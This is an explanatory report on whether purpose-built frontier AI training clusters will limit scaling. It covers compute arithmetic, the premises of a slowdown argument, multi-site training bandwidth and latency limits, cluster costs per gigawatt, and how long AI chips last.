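# Do Single-Purpose Training Clusters Limit the Scaling of AI?

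## What is a frontier training cluster, and why might it limit AI progress?

A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together, along with their buildings, cooling and power supply. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use very large clusters to train frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence when they come out. Each generation has needed a bigger cluster than the one before. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The campus it uses today in Abilene, Texas, has well over a hundred times the computing power and cost about $31 billion, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware from outside the companies. Some forecasters, including Vladimir Nesov in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), doubt that this growth can last much beyond the end of the decade, and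 expect AI progress to slow when it stops.

### The parts of a cluster

The basic component of a training cluster is the accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications and additions at once, since these make up nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network. Its speed is measured in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip in 2024 clusters, peaks at about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP per second. Its predecessor, the A100, reaches about a third of that, and its successor, Blackwell, about two and a half times as much. Google and Amazon design their own chips. To compare sites with different hardware, analysts convert each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines by the peak performance of one H100.

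Eight H100s usually share a server. Blackwell chips also come in racks of 72, with links between them so fast that software can treat the rack almost as one very large chip. Switches and optical cable then join the racks into a cluster. All the chips in a training run work on the same model at the same time, with groups of chips processing different batches of text. Every few seconds, the system has to average the resulting corrections across all the groups before the next step can start, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Crusoe, which designed and built the Abilene campus, planned each of its eight buildings for up to 50,000 Blackwell chips on a single network (Crusoe, 2025).

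Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so a site needs more cooling as it adds computing power. The chillers outside are large enough to count in satellite images, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts combine such images with permits and company statements to estimate what a site contains. Cooling can also fail. Winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and put several buildings out of action for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026).

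A data center's reported power depends on what is being measured. Epoch AI's *GPUs power usage in AI data centers* distinguishes between the power used by the chips alone, the servers around them, all the computing equipment, and the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. Epoch AI's *Data centers* estimates that the whole facility uses 20–50% more power than the computing equipment. This is why some accounts describe Abilene as an 824-megawatt site and others as a 1.2-gigawatt one. Its electricity arrives through two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of a gigawatt, and part of it comes from gas turbines next to the buildings.

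Servers and networking account for about nine-tenths of the cost of a campus of 100,000 H100s, according to a breakdown in the discussion under Nesov's post. The total is about $49,000 per chip: $33,800 for servers, about $10,000 for networking, and about $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power equipment.

### What companies use the chips for

The final training run is the continuous computation that produces a model for release. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it based on how well it did. Before and alongside the final run, researchers test which methods work, mostly on smaller models. Once the model is finished, the company runs it for users, which is called inference.

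Inference takes the largest share of AI developers' compute, 60–80% according to the developer disclosures collected in *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The report also estimates that a single frontier training run, while it lasts, occupies only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips, so the world has enough chips for any one run. The argument for a limit is about how many chips a company can bring together for the final run, since experiments and inference can be split into jobs that smaller clusters can handle. One site may serve more than one of these purposes. Tom's Hardware reported that by March 2026 Abilene was running both training and inference.

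### How much a cluster can train

Four numbers determine the total arithmetic in a training run, which is its training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run uses. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because parts fail. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, has a combined peak of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Over three and a half months, or about 9.1 million seconds, the run comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov, who makes these assumptions, rounds the result down to 3 × 10²⁶.

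Increasing the compute used in a training run requires more chips, faster chips, more time or higher utilisation. Utilisation could rise from 40% to at most 100%, a factor of 2.5, and nobody gets close to 100%. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth since 2018 has come from using more chips at once, with longer runs second and faster chips third.

Another rule of thumb connects the same total to the model that comes out:

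training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words (or of other data) from which it learns. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and roughly four more when the training procedure works out the correction. Meta's Llama 3 405B serves as a check. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta found about 40 tokens per parameter to be the best ratio, which makes some 16 trillion tokens. Six times the product of the two is 3.9 × 10²⁵, and the figure that Nesov cites for the model is 4 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, the 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the 100,000-H100 cluster would train a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters on nearly 50 trillion tokens. Because parameters and tokens grow together, nine times the compute means only three times the parameters. (Many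 recent models activate just a part of the network for each token, and then only the active parameters count.)

The table applies the first formula to three generations of clusters, using the same 40% and 3.5 months for each. The chip counts and speeds come from Nesov, an outsider working from public reports and rumours.

| Year | System | Chips | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Compute of one run (FLOP) |
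|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's cluster | about 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | Clusters for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | Abilene, as planned | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold per year. Estimates for GPT-4's training cluster range from 20,000 to 25,000 chips, a small difference compared with this growth.

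The last row was a forecast when Nesov wrote it in 2025, before any building at Abilene was operating, and it has held up fairly well. Epoch AI now puts the campus at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 400,000 Blackwell chips, which is the bottom of his range. Its cost estimate of $31.2 billion is above his $22–28 billion. The schedule slipped by a few months. Crusoe had planned to finish in mid-2026, but as of September Oracle, which owns the chips, had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI puts the start of the last two at around 1 November, a guess based on the pace of construction. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a larger multiple for Abilene, more than 250 times the computing power of GPT-4's machine. A difference in number format may explain the gap. Blackwell chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and dividing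 Abilene's 8-bit speed by the 16-bit speed of 25,000 A100s gives about 270.

More importantly, the Abilene row assumes that every chip on the campus joins one run. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network connects them, so its totals do not establish that the campus works as a single cluster. Abilene is also no longer the largest site. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

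### The argument for a limit

Put as a chain of premises, the case that clusters will hold AI back goes like this.

1. A frontier training run needs one large system, purpose-built. Chips that a company rents here and there, or has left over at older sites, will not do, because the run needs them all in step.

2. That system is outclassed for training in about two years, and it is worth little in any other use. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar and per watt, so a rival who buys later trains a better model for the same money.

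3. The successor costs several times more. On Nesov's figures a leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the 2026 generation about five times that.

4. Power and capital cannot grow at that pace for long. Carried forward, Nesov's trend asks for $770 billion for a single system by 2030.

5. Longer runs and better algorithms cannot fill the gap. If they could, models would keep improving at the old rate on clusters that had almost stopped growing.

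So AI performance grows more slowly than it has in recent years.

The third and fourth premises alone imply that the growth of training compute will slow, since a bill that more than doubles every year must at some point exceed what anyone will pay. The first two imply that this limit will arrive sooner, because each new generation would be easier to pay for if a company could pool its old clusters with its new one, or earn back the cost of an old one by using it for inference. The fifth is needed to extend the conclusion from compute to performance, since the other four concern only the budget for building clusters.

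No single author argues equally strongly for all five premises. Nesov relies mostly on the third and fourth. His calculation keeps the length of a training run fixed. In support of the fifth premise, he suggests that natural text for pretraining will run short around the same time, and that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has from pretraining. His argument also depends on AI not having become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* supports part of the fourth premise with a different argument, that bigger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see whether the last one paid off before they commit to the next. But its claim is mainly about a company's total stock of chips, and it allows that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year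 for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of those chips.

Epoch AI has also published the best-known case on the other side. *AI in 2030* found that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and judged that it would probably keep doing so until 2030, with investment as the main uncertainty. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays within a training computation as possible technical constraints. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, are more guarded than people sometimes suggest. They consider current trends consistent with continued improvement, and think it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its current pace, or speeds up dramatically.

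### A ceiling or a slower rate

"Limit" here can mean a hard ceiling or a slower rate of growth. A hard ceiling would be an amount of training compute that nobody can exceed, regardless of money or time. At a slower rate, training compute keeps growing but takes longer to double.

Nesov argues that once spending on the largest system stops rising, growth in training compute will fall back to about 1.4 times a year, the pace at which chips give more computing per dollar. Training compute would then double about every two years, compared with under seven months at 3.55 times a year. If companies build the next generation of systems, he expects training compute to rise around 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take another 22 years to rise that much again. A commenter on the post who started from chip production instead of budgets got about 1.56 times a year, which is still a large slowdown.

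On this reading, the two camps disagree less about this decade than their titles suggest. Nesov's 2028 system would train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and growth of 1.4 times a year would bring that to roughly 10²⁹ in 2030. Epoch AI's projection for the largest models of 2030, which includes no slowdown, is also 10²⁹. The two camps would clearly disagree only about the 2030s, which Epoch AI's projection does not cover.

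## Does a frontier training run need one purpose-built site?

The first premise of the argument for a limit is correct for current training methods: the chips in a frontier run must stay synchronized. Whether they must also be on one site depends on what they send each other and how often, which varies enormously with how engineers divide the work.

### How engineers divide the work

In each step, the chips together process a batch of text, which in a large run holds millions or tens of millions of tokens. Before the next step, they have to average their gradients, which are lists of corrections with one number for each parameter.

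Engineers can spread a training step over many chips in four main ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups need to communicate only once per step, to add up their gradients and share the total.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips, called a stage, holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next stage. If the whole batch went through as a single unit, only one stage would be busy at a time, so engineers split it into microbatches and feed them in one after another. In a simple schedule with *p* stages and *m* microbatches, each stage is idle for (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. With eight stages, that is 47% for eight microbatches and 10% for 64. Better schedules remove nearly all of this idle time.

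Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a single layer. Each chip computes part of an answer, and the chips have to combine the parts after every one or two multiplications. Each multiplication may take only a millisecond or so, so engineers keep tensor parallelism to chips with very fast links, usually within one server or rack. The fourth way, expert parallelism, works only for models in which each token passes through a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, and tokens travel between them in every layer.

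Large runs combine these methods. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the cluster that trained Falcon-180B had 64 copies of the model. Each copy was split into eight pipeline stages, and eight chips in each stage shared every multiplication, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

The methods put very different loads on a network. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a formula for each. Suppose a company splits the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B between two sites, with 16 million tokens per step. By these formulas, data parallelism sends about 0.8 trillion numbers between the sites per step, and pipeline parallelism sends about 0.5 trillion. Tensor parallelism sends about 130 trillion, in hundreds of exchanges, and the chips have to wait for each one. A signal takes five milliseconds to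 travel 1,000 km through fibre, so the chips would be idle most of the time. The obvious arrangement is to keep tensor parallelism inside the rack and use data parallelism between sites.

Working in step also means that a run goes only as fast as its slowest part. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one chip running 10% slow makes the entire run 10% slower. It describes a ByteDance run whose utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as one chip after another slowed slightly. Utilisation recovered after engineers removed the slow chips and restarted from a saved copy of the model. On a million chips, that loss would be like leaving 250,000 idle. An outright failure can be worse, because without special precautions a single failed chip forces all the others to restart from the last saved copy. A slow or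 broken link between two sites holds up a run in the same way.

### How much data has to cross between sites

Llama 3 405B is a convenient example because Meta published so much about it. Its training took about a million steps of roughly six seconds each. At four bytes per parameter, the gradient that each site has to send is:

405 billion parameters × 4 bytes = 1.6 terabytes ≈ 13 terabits

If the exchange takes one second of each six-second step, the sites need a link of about 13 terabits per second in each direction. This is thousands of times faster than an office internet connection, but long-distance fibre can carry it. Patel and colleagues report that typical new installations carry 20–60 terabits per second on one pair of fibres, and companies lay hundreds or thousands of pairs at once on land because digging the trench costs far more than the fibre.

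The bandwidth needed between sites grows faster than the model. Together, 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips have about 80 times the computing power of the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama. Since training compute rises with the square of the parameter count, they would suit a model about nine times larger, with some 3.5 trillion parameters and a gradient nine times the size. Using 72 chips per sequence of text instead of eight makes up for the larger model, and each chip is 2.5 times as fast, so a training step would shorten to about 2.4 seconds. Sending nine times the data in 40% of the time requires a link about 22 times as fast, or roughly 300 terabits per second, which would fill between five and fifteen fibre pairs. A company might have to lay new cable, and the permits and construction could take a long time.

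Delay matters much less at this level. Light in glass fibre takes about 43 milliseconds to make a round trip between the US coasts, which is under 1% of Llama's six-second step and under 2% of the 2.4-second one. Patel and colleagues expect delay to become the tighter constraint in the long run, because a company can always add fibre but cannot speed up light. Their reasoning is sound, but the point where delay starts to matter looks distant. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 considered an 11,000 km loop of fibre around the United States, with 110 milliseconds of delay per step. At 60 million tokens per step, a 300-day run could still reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than ten thousand times what the whole Abilene campus could do in 3.5 months.

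Sites could also exchange updates less often. Patel and colleagues describe schemes in which the buildings on a campus synchronise frequently, and distant regions do so only after a number of steps. Asynchronous methods let each site continue without waiting for the rest, but the sites' copies drift apart, and merging them can damage the model. Patel and colleagues expected a shift away from fully synchronous training, which all the frontier models they discuss had used as of 2024.

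### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is the most detailed public plan for a run of this kind. It spreads 10 gigawatts of computing over the eastern half of the United States, with a data centre beside each of 23 gas power plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia. Each plant has 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre joins the sites. The plants are only stand-ins, since their owners may not have that power to sell, but they give realistic distances.

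Together, the sites hold 3.7 million Blackwell chips in 51,000 racks. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is what Nesov expects of a single 2028 system. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active per token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

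Epoch AI aimed to add at most 5% to the training time, which leaves about a quarter of a second per step for the sites to exchange gradients. In a ring, each site passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbours, which add their own contributions and pass them on. Each link therefore carries an amount of data about equal to the size of the model, however many sites there are. At 16 bits per parameter, this is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). A link of 6 petabits per second can send it in 190 milliseconds, and the distance between sites adds another 24.

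Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but providing it would add little to the project's cost. Epoch AI estimates $410 million for the network ($290 million for the fibre and its installation, and $120 million for switches), compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the racks. At worst, the training run would take 105 days instead of 100. Epoch AI concludes that large pretraining runs don't need one contiguous installation, contrary to the usual belief, and that difficulty in finding power at one location is unlikely to slow AI scaling much.

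The 5% figure depends heavily on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps and so fewer exchanges, but past a point called the critical batch size, extra text in a batch hardly improves the update. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens per batch from experiments by Bergsma and colleagues on much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI gives for comparison, used at most 63 million tokens per batch. With batches of that size, the imagined run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and an exchange of 214 milliseconds per step would lengthen it by almost 80% instead of 5%. Engineers can reduce this delay by sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. Doubling the fibre capacity in the same trench would cut the delay from almost 80% to about 45%, and at Epoch AI's prices it would add only about $150 million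 to the cost.

The study also assumes that engineers have solved the coordination of chips within each site, and it does not quantify failures of the links between sites. Epoch AI itself expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can find enough power. Distributed runs have more points of failure, need more complicated software, and require permits in several states. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to choose several sites over one only above about 10 gigawatts.

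### What companies have done so far

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model of its first Gemini generation, across several data centres in 2023. As in the arrangement described above, each copy of the model ran within a group of 4,096 of Google's own chips, and the groups trained in step using data parallelism. Google has not said how far apart the buildings were. It again used several buildings for Gemini 2.5, which Epoch AI believes were close together, perhaps on one campus in Ohio. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, though this does not show how far apart they were. It has also described training jobs that cover several data centres on the same power grid. Google's sites suit this regional approach. Three of its campuses around Council Bluffs and Omaha are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth is some 50 miles away in Lincoln. Patel and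 colleagues expected them to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

Regional training avoids the limits of a single building or campus, though possibly not those of the local grid. Less evidence supports training over longer distances. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Epoch AI cites this test in support of its plan.

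Microsoft announced in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* (2025) that it had connected its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta directly to the one in Wisconsin so that they could train models together. The sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for the Atlanta site alone is about 769,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $24.1 billion. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes separate network layers for traffic within a rack, within a site and between sites, which suit the different needs of tensor and data parallelism. TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre to this network in a year and that OpenAI is among its users. Microsoft has put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. If all of that were available between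 two sites, it would cover the 300 needed for half a million B200s, but it is a fifteenth of what each link in Epoch AI's ring would carry.

Fairwater is good evidence that one of the largest builders expects long-distance training to be worth paying for. It is weaker evidence that the method works at full scale, because builders announce what a network is for before they train models on it. Linking existing sites can also fail, as an attempt to join Colossus 1 in Memphis to other campuses did.

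The evidence so far casts more doubt on the need for one site than on the need for purpose-built sites. Fairwater's two sites share a design, and all 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan have the same new chips and dedicated fibre. Data parallelism does not strictly require sites to match. Patel and colleagues note that a campus with 75,000 chips can work alongside one with 100,000 if it processes about three-quarters as much of each batch. A site with older chips could likewise take a smaller share. But clusters have recently grown so quickly that an older one would add little. A 2024 cluster of 100,000 H100s has about 9% of the computing power planned for Abilene in 2026, so it would add at most 9% to a run there, while the gradient to exchange at every step would be just as large.

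### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Pretraining is the hardest stage to spread out, which is why Epoch AI used it as the test case. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is the model's attempts at tasks. One attempt at a mathematics problem does not depend on another, so thousands of small groups of chips can separately run copies of the model. After each attempt, the site sends back the text and perhaps a score. Sixteen million tokens at four bytes each come to 64 megabytes, about 1/25,000 of the gradient that Llama's training exchanged for the same number of tokens.

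Updating the model on those attempts is still ordinary training and needs the same fast links, but it can happen at one central site. That site must periodically send out new parameters, which for a model of Llama's size amount to hundreds of gigabytes. Delays do less harm here because the outlying sites can keep generating attempts with a slightly old version while the new one arrives, although those attempts are somewhat less useful for training. Epoch AI cites INTELLECT-2, a project of the start-up Prime Intellect, for a discussion of how decentralised reinforcement learning works.

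Synthetic data, meaning training text that an existing model writes, is even easier to spread across sites. The model does not change while it writes, so the sites have no updates to exchange, and they can check and filter the text before sending it. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated, speculatively, that generating a good synthetic dataset would take about as much compute as training the next model on it, in which case half the total could run almost anywhere. A more extreme example comes from games, where DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train the network. As reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, a smaller part of the total needs a tightly connected cluster.

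### Limits that more sites would not remove

A company with unlimited sites, power and fibre would still have trouble scaling a training run beyond some size, because the steps must happen one after another. Doubling a model's parameters and training tokens takes four times the compute, so finishing in the same three months takes four times the chips. If the batch size stays the same, the run has twice as many steps, and each step has only twice the work to divide among four times the chips. Each chip therefore does half as much work per step.

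Chips handle small pieces of work inefficiently. To multiply two square matrices with *d* rows, a chip performs about 2*d*³ operations but moves only 3*d*² numbers in and out of memory. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the traffic only to a quarter. When the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows, an H100 working with 8-bit numbers takes longer to move the data than to do the arithmetic. The links between chips become a bottleneck in a similar way.

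Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the best combination of parallelism methods for each size of training run. They define the limit of efficient training as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For three-month runs on H100s, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The limit for dense models was slightly higher on A100s, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than memory and network speed when it moved from the A100 to the H100.

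Nesov and Epoch AI both project that the largest runs of 2030 will exceed this threshold, which is only five times what all of Abilene could do in one run. Training can continue well beyond it, but less efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall there in inverse proportion to roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times the chips would still do about five times the work, at about twice the cost per operation.

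The latency wall is a harder limit. However many chips share the work, a step takes at least as long as the unavoidable delays in passing from the first layer to the last and back. Epoch AI derives the limit as follows. Suppose a model has *N* parameters and trains on 20*N* tokens, the ratio from the well-known Chinchilla study, in batches of *B* tokens. The run then has 20*N*/*B* steps. Each layer involves two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, each with a delay *t*, so a step through *L* layers takes at least 4*Lt*. All the steps have to fit into the training time *T*:

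(20*N*/*B*) × 4*Lt* ≤ *T*, which gives *N* ≤ *TB*/(80*Lt*)

With three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. The other Epoch AI estimate, from the 2024 study of scaling to 2030, ranges from 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. It assumes much larger batches and up to nine months of training, but also longer delays between servers. Extra chips don't help beyond the limit set by these delays, but a company can always make up for a shortage of bandwidth by buying more equipment and accepting the waste.

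Better hardware or larger batches would move both limits. The table gives estimates of the scale at which three-month training runs of dense models on H100s would stop being efficient. The 3 × 10³⁰ estimate is from Epoch AI, and the rest are from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

| Change | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None (2024 networks, cautious batch sizes) | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
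| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size growing with roughly the square root of the training data | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch size growing as DeepSeek reported in 2024 | 3 × 10³³ |

Nvidia's 72-chip racks are a step towards the third row. Cutting delays is harder. Delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

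Batch size makes the most difference, and outsiders know little about it. Both limits rise with the square of the batch size, so batches ten times larger allow runs a hundred times bigger, other things being equal. The cautious assumption is that the critical batch size grows with about the cube root of the parameter count. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found the faster growth shown in the table's fifth row, and Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt plan relies on a similar rule. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard the DeepSeek rule as rather optimistic. They suspect that the leading companies are keeping secret better information than anyone has published, and Epoch AI also thinks those companies have measured how the critical batch size grows.

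The limits also rise with the square of the training time, so longer runs help. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars, so money would probably constrain a company before the latency wall did.

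## What is a training cluster worth once a newer one exists?

How tightly money limits cluster growth depends partly on how much of an old cluster's price its owner can recover after building a better one. The second premise of the argument for a limit is that a cluster is worth little after about two years, once newer ones outclass it. A chip loses value as it ages because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, and it may lose further value when it moves from training to another job. Economists use the term asset specificity for how much value an asset loses when it moves from its intended use to its next best one. A railway tunnel is highly specific, while a delivery van is not, since almost any business can use a van.

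### What each part costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for buildings and cooling, and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure, such as substations and the grid connection. The campus would hold about 1,170 racks, each with 72 Nvidia chips. At $4 million each, the racks cost about $4.7 billion, and most of the remaining equipment budget goes to networking and storage.

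This comes to about $41 billion per gigawatt. Two Goldman Sachs analysts, Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, use different assumptions that lead to nearly the same total. They allow $80,500 and 3 kilowatts for each of Nvidia's next-generation chips (including its share of a server), $15 million per megawatt for buildings, and $2.5 million per megawatt for power supply. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the site's power, which leaves enough for about 278,000 chips per gigawatt:

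278,000 × $80,500 + $15 billion + $2.5 billion ≈ $40 billion

Buildings and power, though, make up 44% of the Goldman Sachs total and 32% of Van Nieuwerburgh's. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Abilene is $26 billion per gigawatt based on the site's 1.2-gigawatt power figure, or $38 billion based on its 824-megawatt figure.

Lee and Greenbaum give typical lives of four to six years for chips, about 20 years for buildings, and 25 years or more for power infrastructure. The table shows Van Nieuwerburgh's costs for one gigawatt, spread evenly over the life of each asset, without interest. It uses 20 years for the buildings and power infrastructure and three alternative lives for the computing equipment.

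| Life of equipment | Equipment, per year | Buildings and power, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $14 billion | $0.65 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 4 years | $7 billion | $0.65 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 6 years | $4.7 billion | $0.65 billion | $5.3 billion |

An owner who could use the equipment for only two years would pay almost three times as much per year as one who could use it for six. No other assumption about the site affects the annual cost nearly as much. Halving the life of the buildings and power infrastructure would add $0.65 billion a year. Electricity for the whole site costs about $1.1 billion a year at an average US price of about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

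### Why some published costs are much lower

In a podcast interview in October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the cost of capacity at roughly "15 billion a gigawatt". Feeley, who writes a newsletter about AI and business, assumes this includes the chips and spreads it over 5.5 years, or $2.7 billion a year. But $15 billion is less than the chips alone would cost at either of the prices above, and it is exactly what Lee and Greenbaum allow for the buildings. Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta gains by owning data centres instead of paying cloud companies, so he may have meant the data centres without the chips.

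SpaceX, which owns the Colossus clusters in Memphis, put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at only $2.7 million per megawatt. The figure appeared in an early draft of its stock market prospectus, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Morningstar calls this a roughly fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 million per megawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh gave that price for the building alone in a March 2026 draft, so SpaceX's figure almost certainly leaves out the chips too.

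### How long chips keep working

The best public data on how long AI chips last come from academic supercomputers, and most of them point to a much longer life than the one to three years of heavy use that some investors expect. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the investors' figure to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois machine with 1,168 Nvidia chips, including A100s and H100s. The A100s and similar chips had 63,253 errors, more than half of them from a single defective chip. Errors mostly caused delays. Staff could usually clear one by resetting the chip or restarting its server, though one restart took 23 hours. Each server was available about 99.5% of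 the time. Cui and colleagues estimated that operators of larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures.

Few of Delta's chips needed replacing. Zeoli counts six replacements among 448 A100s observed for 895 days and 608 H100s observed for 146 days. That is 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. At those rates, 95–98% of chips would last six years. The H100 figure is weak evidence because it rests on about two replacements, and Cui and colleagues found that Delta's H100s were busy only about 20% of the time, much less than chips in a training cluster. Oak Ridge National Laboratory provides a better test of heavy use, having run 27,756 older V100 chips at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them ever had a memory error that the chip could not correct, though this figure excludes other types of fault.

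An earlier Oak Ridge machine, Titan, did far worse. Ostrouchov and colleagues studied its 18,688 chips, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts this to a failure rate of about 0.3 per year, which would leave only one chip in six working after six years. The replacement chips Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, so the original batch may have been unusually poor.

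Over 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted the run 220 times, or about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli points out that people often repeat this as a 9% failure rate, although most such chips work again after a restart.

Wear alone is unlikely to end a modern chip's use within six years. H100s came out in 2022, so nobody has six years of data on them, but Google Cloud retired the last of its older P100s nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight.

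### Why a cluster leaves the frontier after two years

Nesov assumes that computing hardware stays at the cutting edge for about two years. It falls behind mainly because newer systems cost more, and only in small part because chips improve. At the growth rates he uses, the largest training system becomes 12.6 times as powerful in two years, while a dollar buys only about twice as much computing. The remaining factor of more than six comes from higher spending.

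A new cluster is therefore more powerful than a two-year-old one mainly because it is bigger. If companies stopped increasing their spending on the largest cluster, the two-year-old one would have half the computing power of the newest instead of a twelfth, and it could still contribute usefully to a training run. The two-year life results partly from the growth that Nesov expects to end, so it would lengthen as growth slowed.

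Companies use longer lives in their accounts because they count any profitable use of the equipment. In January 2025, Meta extended the expected life of most of its servers and networking equipment to 5.5 years. This reduced its depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life, by $2.92 billion in 2025. The same month, Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI and machine learning. Feeley considers this disagreement between two experienced operators more informative than most analysts' models.

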